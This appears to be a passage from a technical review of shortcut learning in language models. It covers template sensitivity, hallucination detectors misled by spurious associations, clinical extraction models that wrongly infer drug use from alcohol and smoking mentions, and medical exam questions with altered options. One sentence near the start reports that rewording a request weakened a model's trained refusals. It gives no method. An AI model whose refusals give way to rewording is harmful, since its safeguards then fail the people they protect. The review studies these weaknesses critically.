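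On the inference items, Llama-4-Maverick scored about the same in-domain and cross-domain on all four versions. Shaib and colleagues interpret this as memorisation, but it would also fit a model that worked out the task from the two sentences despite a garbled instruction. GPT-4o's scores fell with synonyms on both tasks but did not change with disfluent instructions on tweets. On the inference items, it scored twice as high with nonsense instructions as with synonyms, which is hard to explain by either grammar or meaning. Results on other tasks were also mixed. With antonyms, GPT-4o fell by 38 points on news summaries but gained one point on a sense-making task.

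The sorting step would create accuracy gaps even if no template had any link to a domain. Suppose one template is clear and another is confusing, whatever the subject. The model will tend to succeed with the clear template, which then counts as in-domain, and fail with the confusing one, which counts as cross-domain. Synonym versions are likely to be about as clear or confusing as the originals, so accuracy on them will also tend to be lower in the cross-domain group. The procedure also discards items that the model gets right with every template, so its scores can't be used to estimate how many ordinary questions are affected.

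The samples may also be very small. Shaib and colleagues give no sample sizes for these scores, but Llama-4-Maverick's four in-domain scores on tweets (33%, 67%, 83% and 50%) are all multiples of one sixth, and its cross-domain scores are all multiples of one ninth. Groups of six and nine prompts would produce these scores. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2.

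A separate case study found that the wording of a request could also weaken a model's trained refusals, which makes the problem relevant to security.

Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The more recent *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models for a related weakness, but not for sensitivity to grammar. One example question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to get there too. On 500 everyday questions with a tempting wrong answer, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

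On another 2,925 questions, which asked models to distinguish between similar scientists, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. Models made many of these errors even though they could state the relevant fact when asked for it separately. The questions were designed to mislead, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use, but they show that strong associations can still cause errors in recent models.

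### Error detectors and spurious correlations

Such errors would matter less if a system could detect when its answer was likely to be false and decline to give it. Developers have three main ways to detect these false answers, often called hallucinations. They can measure the model's confidence, using either the probabilities it assigns to its words or its own rating. They can ask the same question repeatedly and check whether the answers agree. Or they can train a probe, a small classifier that uses the network's internal values to estimate whether an answer is false.

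In November 2025, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, examined whether these methods still work when a spurious correlation causes the error. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, a university, an employer and three other attributes, and trained small models on texts about half of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute. Otherwise, the attribute was a random choice from *K* possible values. The value associated with a surname is therefore right with probability

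ρ + (1 − ρ)/*K*.

For example, if ρ is 0.9 and there are 100 possible cities, guessing the birth city from the surname is right 90.1% of the time.

The researchers then asked about people from the training texts and about nonexistent people, whom they created by changing middle names. A detector should flag the answers about the nonexistent people. Some detectors did this well when ρ was 0, but all became less reliable as ρ rose, and most failed at 0.9. The same happened when they taught the invented facts to SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model.

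The model's confidence in these answers is not unreasonable, since the guess would be right about 90% of the time if a real newcomer's birth city followed the same rule. But the model has no information about that particular person. A confidence score shows how strongly the model favours an answer, and a surname can produce as strong a preference as a fact the model has read.

Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for kernel regression, a method that approximates very wide neural networks. Suppose 99% of labels in one region of the data are +1 and the other 1% are −1, so the expected label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Under the theorem's assumptions, the model's output for new inputs in this region approaches 0.98 as the training set grows. With enough training data, a rule that flags only outputs below a fixed threshold lower than 0.98 will therefore miss unsupported answers there. A model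 that memorised every example without generalising would be easy to check but almost useless for new cases. The proof does not cover language models answering medical questions.

In another experiment, the researchers used the question's template as the cue instead of a surname, and linked it to a person's profession. They measured the detection of false answers by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a model's words are under its own predictions, had an AUROC near 1 when template and profession were unrelated, but its AUROC fell sharply as the link grew stronger.

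To study existing models, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They could not control the correlations in the models' training data, so they measured how often the entities in a question and its answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. They calculated this overlap as |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A is the set of articles mentioning the question's entities and B is the set mentioning the answer's. A group of models that included GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 tended to be more confident and answer more consistently when the overlap was greater. For two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, most detectors did barely better than guessing on the 20% of questions with the highest overlap.

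When asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020, a model answered "Association for Computing Machinery" instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The wrong society had an overlap of 0.0785 with "computer scientist", compared with 0.0099 for the right one. Overlap is only a rough measure of a spurious correlation, because names also appear together when the answer is true. The evidence from the invented people is stronger, since the researchers set the correlation themselves.

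*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in internal probes and other detectors without using invented facts. The researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name inside the model to identify association errors, which are false answers that depend heavily on that name. An example is saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city with many real connections to him. For LLaMA-3-8B, detectors had an AUROC of about 0.48 to 0.69 on association errors and 0.86 to 0.93 on other false answers. Only 16% of the model's false answers were association errors, so the detectors still worked for most mistakes.

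Published scores for detectors can also contain artefacts. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six test collections and found that four, including the medical and legal ones, put the correct answer in the prompt. Simply comparing the wording of true and false answers, without access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.71 on the medical collection and 0.89 on the legal one. On one of the two collections without this flaw, two trained probes still reached about 0.91, but on the other, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Some probes can therefore detect errors when the prompt does not contain the answer, but this result does not necessarily carry over to another collection.

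### A system that abstains when unsure

A system that abstains below a confidence threshold mainly avoids low-confidence errors. Raising the threshold may do little to prevent confident errors based on an association, while causing the system to decline more questions it would have answered correctly.

Training a model to refuse has a similar limitation. Wang and colleagues taught models to say "I don't know" about unknown people, but stronger correlations lowered both the refusal rate and accuracy on known people. Models with a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones. Cheang and colleagues achieved refusal rates of 82% on errors without a strong association but only 33% on association errors.

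If those two rates applied to all of LLaMA-3-8B's false answers, the total would fall from 8,787 to about 2,270, but the share due to associations would rise from 16% to about 41%. This is only a rough illustration, because the rates come from separate training runs. Abstention can thus make a system much safer while leaving a larger proportion of errors that look familiar and plausible. In a clinic, these might be answers that fit most patients with a condition but not the patient in question.

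Rewording a question can expose some errors that repeating it misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear under an equivalent wording from those that recur however the question is phrased. An error tied to a sentence template should disappear. One tied to a surname or profession is likely to recur, since every wording still contains the cue. To catch it, someone has to check the answer against a source outside the model, such as the patient's record or the text of the judgment.

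## Drug use inferred from mentions of alcohol and smoking

Checking an answer against a patient's record helps only if the record is right, and researchers are developing language models to fill in parts of that record from clinicians' free text. Some of these models extract information from the social history, the part of a clinical note that covers a patient's home life, work, and use of alcohol, tobacco and drugs. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked language models to extract drug use from such passages. The models often reported drug use where the notes recorded none, especially if the patient drank or smoked.

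### The notes and the task

The passages come from the Social History Annotation Corpus (SHAC), which Kevin Lybarger and colleagues introduced in *Annotating Social Determinants of Health Using Active Learning* (2020). The corpus contains 4,480 social histories, 1,880 of them from MIMIC-III, a public database of critical-care records, and the rest from the University of Washington. Four medical students labelled the histories, according to *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023). Their agreement on which words introduced a mention of drugs, alcohol or tobacco had a kappa of 0.94 to 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

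Each mention has a trigger, such as the word "alcohol", and a status of none, current or past. The labelling rules in *Prompt-based Extraction of Social Determinants of Health Using Few-shot Learning* (2023) give "denies" and "no history" as typical wording for the status.

Sakib and colleagues questioned the models about the MIMIC-III passages in two steps. A model first had to copy out any words that referred to drugs, then choose a status for each. In the invented example "Patient occasionally uses alcohol. Denies any illicit drug use," the correct status is current for alcohol and none for drugs. Notes that give no information about drugs also count as negative.

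The task is to report what the clinician wrote, not to estimate what the patient probably does. Inferring drug use from a mention of alcohol in a patient's record is a shortcut, because it turns a statistical association into a statement about one person. Drinkers may well be more likely than non-drinkers to use drugs, and an estimate of drug use across a population could reasonably take that into account.

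### Why the false positive rate is the measure

Sakib and colleagues mainly report the false positive rate,

FPR = FP / (FP + TN),

where FP is the number of notes without recorded drug use that the model labels current or past, and TN is the number it correctly labels none. They chose this measure because of what a false entry can do to a patient. Citing research on clinicians' attitudes to people who use drugs, they list stigma, discrimination, worse care and a loss of trust in the system. A doctor who reads "current drug use" might, for instance, doubt a patient's account of pain. The researchers did not follow any patients, so they have no estimate of how often such harm occurs.

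The false positive rate does not count drug users whom the model misses, so a model that always answered "none" would have a rate of 0%. Sakib and colleagues give no figures for missed cases, which makes it hard to tell whether a remedy improved a model's reading or only made it less likely to report drug use.

The false positive rate also understates how many of the resulting entries would be wrong. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 patients use drugs and a model has a false positive rate of 20%. It would wrongly label 170 of the other 850 patients as drug users. Even if it found all 150 real cases, more than half of its entries for drug use would be false.

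### Results without examples in the prompt

Llama-3.1-70B is an open model with 70 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. When its prompt contained only instructions, its false positive rate for drug use was 66.21% in notes that recorded current or past alcohol use and 28.83% in those that did not. For smoking, the rates were 61.11% and 29.76%.

These groups overlap because many of the patients who drank also smoked. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of notes, 96 of 145 with alcohol use and 64 of 222 without it, so subtraction can separate drinking from smoking. The table shows the false positives in each group for three versions of the test, including one in which the researchers deleted mentions of alcohol from the notes and one in which they asked the model to reason step by step.

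| Use recorded in the note | Notes without drug use | Original notes | Alcohol mentions deleted | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol and smoking | 86 | 63 (73%) | 56 (65%) | 30 (35%) |
| Alcohol only | 59 | 33 (56%) | 24 (41%) | 19 (32%) |
| Smoking only | 76 | 36 (47%) | 33 (43%) | 12 (16%) |
| Neither | 146 | 28 (19%) | 23 (16%) | 3 (2%) |

The split is approximate. In a separate breakdown by gender, Sakib and colleagues report rates of 82% for women and 85% for men in the group with both habits, which are inconsistent with the overall 73% in their other results.

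Drinking and smoking are each associated with more false positives, even without the other. The "no alcohol" group in the published comparison for alcohol includes 76 smokers, so that comparison understates the contrast. But the model reported drug use in 19% of the notes that recorded neither habit, so it made many errors that these two cues cannot explain.

### What deleting the alcohol mentions leaves unexplained

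The model's higher error rate among drinkers may have causes other than the mention of alcohol, so Sakib and colleagues ran a perturbation test in which they deleted those mentions. The model's false positive rate in notes recording alcohol use fell from 66.21% to 55.17%, or from 96 notes to 80. The rate also fell for the other models they tested, by 5.5 to 13.8 percentage points. This consistency is good evidence that mentions of alcohol have some effect.

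However, the effect is much smaller than the original difference between the groups. The deletion also lowered the rate in notes without alcohol use, from 28.83% to 25.23%, because a sentence denying alcohol use also contains the trigger. The gap between the groups therefore narrowed only from 37 points to 30.

Smoking accounts for part of the remaining gap, because the researchers deleted mentions of one substance at a time, but it cannot account for all of it. Among patients with recorded alcohol use but no recorded smoking, the rate after deletion was still 41%, compared with 16% for patients with neither habit.

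Deleting the alcohol mentions may also have left text that still hints at drug use. Sakib and colleagues describe removing triggers, and in their invented example the trigger is the word "alcohol". Without it, the note would begin "Patient occasionally uses", and a reader might well take the missing word to be a drug. One result suggests that the edits damaged some notes. When the prompt contained three worked examples, deleting alcohol mentions from notes that recorded no alcohol use raised Llama's false positive rate from 11.71% to 16.22%. A phrase such as "denies alcohol or drugs" is harder to read with a word missing.

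Notes about drinkers may also be longer or contain vaguer statements about drugs, which would cause errors whether or not the model associated drinking with drug use. A model might also count alcohol as a drug in the first step and then correctly give its status as current. Defining the category in the prompt might fix that misunderstanding. A counterfactual edit that changed only "drinks socially" to "does not drink" would separate these explanations better than a deletion.

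### Differences between men and women

Llama-3.1-70B's false positive rate for drug use was 71.15% for men and 53.66% for women in notes recording alcohol use, and 66.67% and 50.88% in notes recording smoking. In notes without alcohol use, the rates were almost equal, at 28.42% for men and 29.13% for women.

The group with alcohol use includes only 41 women and 104 men, so the 95% confidence interval for the 17-point difference between them runs from about zero to 35 points. Sakib and colleagues say that the pattern persisted across models, but Qwen-72B had a higher rate for women (68.29%) than for men (60.58%) in the same notes. They also compared different patients rather than changing the gender in each note, so the men's notes may simply have been harder to classify.

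Some of the same researchers later ran a more direct test on other clinical text. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked the smaller Llama-3.1-8B about 16 diseases in hospital discharge summaries, presenting each patient once as male and once as female. The answer changed in 9.7% of summaries for gout and 53.5% for hypertension. The text of the summaries stayed the same, so the stated gender may have contradicted it in one of the two versions, which could explain some of the changes. Still, the experiment shows that the stated gender can affect this model's answers about diseases recorded in a note.

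### Examples, warnings and fine-tuning

Sakib and colleagues added three worked examples to the prompt, or in some cases up to eight. They also added warnings telling the model to judge each behaviour separately, use only explicit information and answer "none" if the note did not mention drugs. They asked it to identify the relevant information and explain its reasoning before answering. Separately, they fine-tuned the 8B model (trained it further) on labelled MIMIC-III notes.

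The table gives false positive rates by recorded alcohol use. The gap is the difference between the rates in percentage points, and the ratio is the first rate divided by the second.

| Model and method | Alcohol use | No alcohol use | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no examples | 66.2% | 28.8% | 37.4 | 2.3 |
| 70B, three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.6 | 4.1 |
| 70B, up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 34.7 | 4.2 |
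| 70B, warnings | 40.7% | 5.4% | 35.3 | 7.5 |
| 70B, step by step | 33.8% | 6.8% | 27.0 | 5.0 |
| 8B, before fine-tuning | 73.1% | 37.4% | 35.7 | 2.0 |
| 8B, after fine-tuning | 32.4% | 12.2% | 20.3 | 2.7 |

Step-by-step prompting reduced the gap between the false-positive rates of drinkers and other patients from 37.4 percentage points to 27.0, but it raised the ratio of the two rates from 2.3 to 5.0. The ratio rose because false positives fell by about half among drinkers, from 96 to 49, and by more than three-quarters among other patients, from 64 to 15. Drinkers' share of all false positives rose from 60% to 77%.

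The gap improved, meaning that fewer extra drinkers per hundred received a false entry, but the ratio worsened because the risk was spread less evenly. A prompt that made the model more cautious about every note could produce this pattern without much weakening its association between alcohol and drugs.

The step-by-step prompt also included worked examples, which account for part of the drop. Adding examples alone lowered the rate among drinkers by 18 points, and the reasoning instructions lowered it by a further 14. Developers now train many models to reason without such instructions, and *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (2026) applies such models to SHAC. Sakib and colleagues tested only models from before that change, so their rates don't reliably indicate how current systems perform.

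Step-by-step prompting can also introduce errors. On the discharge summaries, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner found that it corrected 35.7% of the 8B model's wrong answers but made 47.5% of its correct answers wrong. The result may not apply to the 70B model, because the 8B model is smaller and the 47.5% includes replies that matched none of the permitted options. Still, it shows why a fall in false positives alone is not enough to recommend a prompt.

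Fine-tuning produced the smallest gap for alcohol, but the ratio for smoking rose from 2.2 to 5.0. The test was also in-distribution, since the training and test notes came from the same source.

Further training on general medical text did not solve the problem. With three examples in the prompt, Llama3-Med42-70B, a medical version of Llama, had a false positive rate of 66.9% among drinkers, compared with 48.3% for the ordinary version. Qwen-72B was an exception to the main pattern. With three examples, its false positive rate was 53% for both smokers and non-smokers, so smoking cannot explain its errors.

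### Training on the group with the largest loss

Prompts leave the model itself unchanged. Developers who can retrain it have more direct options, including the worst-group loss introduced earlier. If θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, worst-group training looks for

min_θ max_g E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y) | g],

where ℓ is the loss on one example. For the drug-status task, the groups *g* could be the four combinations of drug use and alcohol use. *UNMASK* credits this objective to Sagawa and colleagues, who published a method called Group DRO in 2020.

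In the two groups without drug use, Llama's error rates were 66% for drinkers and 29% for non-drinkers. Eliminating every error for non-drinkers would reduce the average error rate from 44% to 26%, but the worst-group rate would still be 66%. Worst-group training minimizes the largest group loss, so it has to improve the results for drinkers first, and then for whichever group has the largest loss next.

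The cue must be known and labelled. SHAC already has labels for alcohol and tobacco, but few other collections of clinical notes do. The groups must also be large enough to learn from. Drug users who neither drink nor smoke may be rare, and a model can memorise a few such notes without learning a rule that works for new patients. If a group contains many ambiguous notes, its loss may stay high however long training continues.

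### Edited copies of the text

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the training data instead of the training objective. An editor copies each note, changes the cue in the copies, and keeps the correct label. For example, if a note records social drinking and no drug use, the editor would add a copy that records no drinking and no drug use.

Suppose a training set has notes on 40 drug users, 32 of whom drink, and 60 non-users, 24 of whom drink. Drinking is twice as common among the drug users. Adding a copy of each note with the drinking status reversed means that half the notes in each group record drinking, so drinking status no longer predicts drug use.

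This method also works only if the developer knows the cue and the editor changes nothing else that matters. If the edited notes sound unnatural, the model may learn to recognise them and so replace one shortcut with another, as can happen when BERT is retrained on HANS-like items.

Edited copies can also help after training, when users have no access to the model's weights. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, published such a method in October 2026. A second model makes a copy of the input for each possible value *s* of the cue. The original model assesses every copy, and the method averages the results:

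f_w(x) = Σ_s w_s(x) · M(x_s).

Here x_s is the copy with the cue set to *s*, M(x_s) is the model's probability that the label is positive, and the weights w_s add up to 1. For a clinical note, the copies might describe the patient as a current drinker, a former drinker and a non-drinker.

Matton and colleagues prove which weights are best under their assumptions. If *c* is the content of the text that bears on the label, the best weight for each copy is P_train(*s* | *c*), the probability of that cue value given such content in the training data. The average then becomes

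Σ_s P_train(*s* | *c*) · P_train(*y* = 1 | *c*, *s*) = P_train(*y* = 1 | *c*),

which is the best available prediction that does not depend on the cue. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities match the training data and that the editor changes only the cue.

The difficulty is that the best weights depend on the training data, which users rarely have. Matton and colleagues state this as a consequence of the formula and do not prove a separate theorem about it, but a small invented example shows the problem. Say a model gives a 75% probability of drug use for the copy that mentions drinking and 25% for the copy that does not. These figures are compatible with at least two sets of training data:

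| Drinkers among drug users | Drinkers among non-users | Best weights | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 50% and 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 75% and 25% | 62.5% |

The model's answers to the two copies are the same in both cases, so the weights cannot be determined from them. Matton and colleagues propose either giving every copy equal weight or estimating the weights from the probability the model assigns to each copy's text. Under the assumptions, equal weights rank cases in the best order but give the wrong probabilities. Estimating the weights requires stronger assumptions. A combined version chooses between these options using three checks that don't need labels.

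The researchers tested the combined version on short biographies, where a model had to tell attorneys from paralegals. They trained models on data in which 95% of attorneys were men and 95% of paralegals were women, then reversed the pattern in the test. AUROC fell to 0.27, worse than guessing. Averaging over edited copies raised it to 0.93, about the same as training on balanced data. When the test kept the original pattern, averaging lowered AUROC from 0.99 to 0.92 because it removed gender as a cue, and gender still predicted occupation in that test.

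For models without this training, averaging raised AUROC on the reversed test only from 0.76 to 0.79. The researchers did not test on clinical notes, where a further assumption could easily fail: that the cue and the relevant content are unrelated among cases with the same label. For example, clinicians may write more about drugs when a patient drinks heavily.

### Steering internal activations

Another approach changes the values that a network computes as it processes a text, which researchers call its activations. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) starts with pairs of prompts that differ in the property of interest. It averages the difference between their activations to get a vector *v*, then adds a multiple of *v* to the activations *h* at one layer:

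*h*′ = *h* + *k* · *v*.

FairSteer, a related method, makes the change only if a trained probe classifies the activations as biased. Both methods require someone to know the cue and prepare suitable pairs.

The trajectory method of Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, also published in October 2026, needs neither. It reads the activations but does not alter them. At each layer, it estimates how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no", and compares this margin at an early layer and the last one. It then applies three rules:

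- If both layers favour the same answer and the preference has grown by more than a set threshold, the method pushes the final output towards that answer. This can correct cases in which the model's output differs from the answer its layers favoured.
- If both layers favour "yes" but the preference has not grown enough, it pushes the output towards "no".
- In all other cases, it leaves the output alone.

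On the discharge summaries, the researchers compared the methods using the same subset of documents and the 8B model.

| Method | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Net gain in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 2.0% | 0.3% | 3 |
| FairSteer | 11.0% | 1.5% | 19 |
| Trajectory method | 17.7% | 1.2% | 146 |

The trajectory method did even better on drug status in SHAC, where it corrected 78.9% of the errors and made 2.7% of the correct answers wrong. Removing mentions of alcohol and smoking changed 31.7% of the model's answers before the correction and 16.8% afterwards.

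The second rule only shifts answers from "yes" towards "no", which suits a task where the model reports too much drug use. Part of the gain may come from this asymmetry. In practice, the method requires some labelled examples, because its strength and threshold need tuning for each model and dataset. The main results used settings chosen on the test data, but when the researchers chose the settings on 30% of the documents and tested on the rest, the method still produced a net gain on the drug-status notes in all 200 random splits.

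### Searching for shortcuts nobody has named

The trajectory method can work without knowing the cue, but it does not identify one. *UNMASK*, published in August 2026, searches for cues that people can read and check. A language model is given unlabeled training texts and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. One pattern for inference items tests whether the two sentences share more than two words.

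For MultiNLI, the search started with 625 patterns. The program removed duplicates and faulty code, then looked for associations with a label in one part of the data and checked them in another. It kept ten patterns, including word overlap for entailment and negation for contradiction, both of which researchers had found by other means years before.

The next step tests whether a classifier uses each pattern. The program first selects examples where the pattern is present but its associated label is wrong, and checks whether the classifier still favours that label. Then one language model removes the pattern from a text while trying to preserve the correct answer, and another checks the edit. If the probability of the associated label reliably falls, *UNMASK* counts the pattern as a shortcut. For example, removing the word overlap lowered the probability BERT assigned to entailment by an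 average of 15 percentage points.

BERT used nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, used six. In the test, neither model reliably used the pattern with the strongest association, which was "always" or a similar word in the premise and "never" or a similar word in the hypothesis. This pattern multiplied the odds of contradiction by ten in the data.

*UNMASK* then uses the confirmed patterns to form groups for retraining. When the task was to detect toxic language in online comments, the patterns included words for religious and ethnic groups. Retraining only BERT's last layer on groups of equal size raised accuracy in the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% using groups labelled by hand. This kind of retraining did not help on inference items, where a different remedy worked better.

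The edits are imperfect tests. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. Removing one pattern can also change others, so the measured effect may be larger than that pattern's own contribution.

*UNMASK* can find a cue that nobody has specified in advance, but only if code can detect the cue and the cue predicts the label in the labelled data. It could find a link between the word "alcohol" and drug use if the labelled notes contained one, but it would miss a link that the model had learned from other data and that was absent from those notes. It would also miss a link that depended on a cue too hard to define in code, such as a clinician's disapproving tone.

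## Medical exam questions with the answer options changed or removed

A word such as "alcohol" can hint at the correct label, but a multiple-choice exam question gives a model much more help because it includes the correct answer alongside a few wrong ones. Clinicians don't get such a list with each patient, so a model that relies on one could do well on an exam and fail in a clinic. To measure this reliance, researchers have replaced the correct option, removed all the options, or shown models the options without the question.

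### MedQA and its scores

Most claims about language models and medical exams involve MedQA, which *AgentClinic* (2024) describes as the most common benchmark of medical knowledge. Its questions come from licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. A typical American question describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis or treatment from four or five options. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) included these questions in MultiMedQA, a larger set of medical tests. MedQA also appears on three of the four medical leaderboards compared in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025).

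*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) lists scores on the American questions since 2022. The best model trained specially for the task scored 50.3% in 2022, below the pass mark of 60%. GPT-4 reached 86.1% in 2023, just short of the 87% given for human experts. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal ran fourteen models on the 1,273 test questions. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna both scored 94.7%, and even the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, passed with 67.5%.

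### Replacing the correct option

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that near-perfect scores on MedQA have led to more calls for using language models in clinics. To test what the scores measure, they took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers", a method from *None of the Others* (2025). A clinician checked the modified questions, and they kept the 68 for which the new option was correct. Six models answered the original and modified versions of these questions, with a prompt that asked them to reason step by step.

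| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (92.65%) | 57 of 68 (83.82%) |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 (95.59%) | 54 of 68 (79.41%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 of 68 (80.88%) | 29 of 68 (42.65%) |

The other three models also lost accuracy, but the article's text and table give different figures for how much each one lost. Of the six models, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. All six date from early 2025 or before, and newer models have replaced them.

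Bedi and colleagues argued that a model that reasons through the medicine should do equally well on both versions of a question, because the clinical reasoning is the same. They interpreted the drop in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching, and concluded that a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 42% would be unreliable with unfamiliar patients.

One problem is that the new option was the correct answer to all 68 questions. Regardless of its medical knowledge, a model would score 100% if it always chose that option and zero if it never did. The result therefore depends on the model's tendency to choose "none" as well as on its medical knowledge.

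### Why "none" is a harder answer

Suppose a model gives each option *i* a plausibility *p_i*. To answer an ordinary question, it only has to compare the options, and it succeeds if the correct one has the highest *p_i*. Once someone removes that option, the model has to decide that even the best remaining one is not good enough:

max *p_i* < τ,

where τ is the lowest plausibility it will accept. The ordinary question does not depend on τ at all, so a model can do very well on ordinary questions with a badly chosen τ.

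A model that uses only medical knowledge can still lose many points if its knowledge is partial. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 60 of 100 questions without looking at the options. For the other 40, it knows enough to pick the correct one of the four options half the time, so it scores 80% on the original test. When "none" becomes the correct answer, it still gets the first 60 right but chooses a wrong option for the other 40, so its score falls to 60%.

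*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models compare the options and choose the one that seems least wrong. The paper tests this by replacing the correct options with "None of the above" in questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams. Apart from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, no model scored above 48.5%. Choosing the least wrong option is sensible in an exam where one option is always right, but it becomes a shortcut if the system later has to recognise that none of the diagnoses on a list fits the patient.

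Replacing an option can also make a question ambiguous. Many medical questions ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, so once the original answer is gone, the best remaining option may still be defensible. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) give an example from biology in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*. If a question asks what an unborn vertebrate with its basic structure in place is called, and "a fetus" is no longer an option, "an embryo" looks like a reasonable answer. The clinician's check should have removed such questions from the MedQA test, and 32 of the 100 questions were left out of the final set. But Bedi and colleagues report a check by only one clinician, so it is unknown how often a second would have agreed.

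Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' average score also fell, from 61.4% to 41.8%, when "none of the above" was the correct answer. That is a loss of about a third of their correct answers. By the same measure, DeepSeek-R1 lost 10%, o3-mini 17% and Llama-3.3-70B 47%. The exams were different, so these figures can't be used to rank the models against the students. But they do undermine the assumption that anyone who reasons properly will score the same on both versions.

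### Adding "none" as a wrong answer

One control replaces a wrong option with "none of the above" and keeps the correct one. If the unfamiliar option alone disrupts a model, its score should fall here too. Tam and colleagues ran this control with 28 models on MMLU questions. Scores stayed close to the originals when "none of the above" replaced a wrong option but fell sharply when it replaced the right one, from 90.8% to 65.7% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 90.1% to 60.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

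The control rules out general disruption, but it does not distinguish a model that relies on seeing a familiar answer from one that tends to avoid choosing "none", because both would do well when "none" is wrong and badly when it is right.

A training experiment by Tam and colleagues helps somewhat with that distinction. They trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of good and bad answers to questions with and without a correct "none" option. Its accuracy when "none" was right rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed (63.2% to 63.6%). When "none" was wrong, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%. The model apparently became more likely to choose "none" without learning much about the subjects, so much of its original drop probably came from where its threshold τ lay. Llama 3 8B is small, and larger models may behave differently.

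The wording of the option also affects how often models choose it. A small Llama model chose the correct option 13.4% of the time when it was worded "Answer not found" and 32.3% of the time when it was worded "None of the above". A measured drop in accuracy therefore applies only to the phrasing tested.

Bedi and colleagues did not run this control on their 68 questions, and they tested no people. Testing doctors or medical students on both versions would show how much of the drop comes from the format. Existing MedQA results cannot provide this comparison. *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* (2023) points out that the benchmark gives overall human scores but none for individual questions. Until someone has tested people on the same items, the drop shows that these models often failed to reject a list of wrong answers, but not that they got the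 original questions right by matching patterns.

### Polish exams with several correct statements, or none

A much larger experiment used Polish professional exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, collected more than 38,000 questions, some with official English versions, and tested 21 models. Every original question had five options. The researchers changed some of them in three ways:

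- Some questions listed numbered statements and offered combinations such as "1 and 2" as options. The researchers removed the combinations, so the model had to list every true statement.
- Others had options such as "answers A and B are correct". The researchers removed these, so the model had to select every correct answer.
- In a third group, "none of the answers is correct" replaced the correct option.

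The table gives accuracy on the Polish final exam for medical graduates, before and after each change.

| Model | Several statements | Several answers | None correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 84.0% → 62.8% | 82.5% → 55.3% | 88.3% → 52.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73.7% → 50.5% | 71.5% → 56.5% | 78.4% → 12.6% |
| MediPhi | 31.8% → 10.0% | 47.2% → 18.3% | 33.5% → 61.0% |

Qwen3.5-122B was the best model overall. Across all the exams, it averaged 77.3% on the original questions and 47.0% on the changed ones.

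The original combinations can make a question much easier. One of the English questions lists three statements about complications of chemotherapy and offers the options "1,2", "all of the above", "1,3", "2 only" and "3 only". Anyone who knows that statement 3 is false can eliminate three options. Both remaining options include statement 2, so it must be true, and the test-taker only has to judge statement 1. Without the combinations, a model has to assess all three statements.

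As with contrast sets, the new scoring is also stricter, because a reply counts as correct only if the whole set is right. Scores would therefore drop somewhat even for a model that did not use the combinations. Lasik and colleagues did not have doctors answer the changed questions, so it is unknown how much of the drop comes from the stricter scoring.

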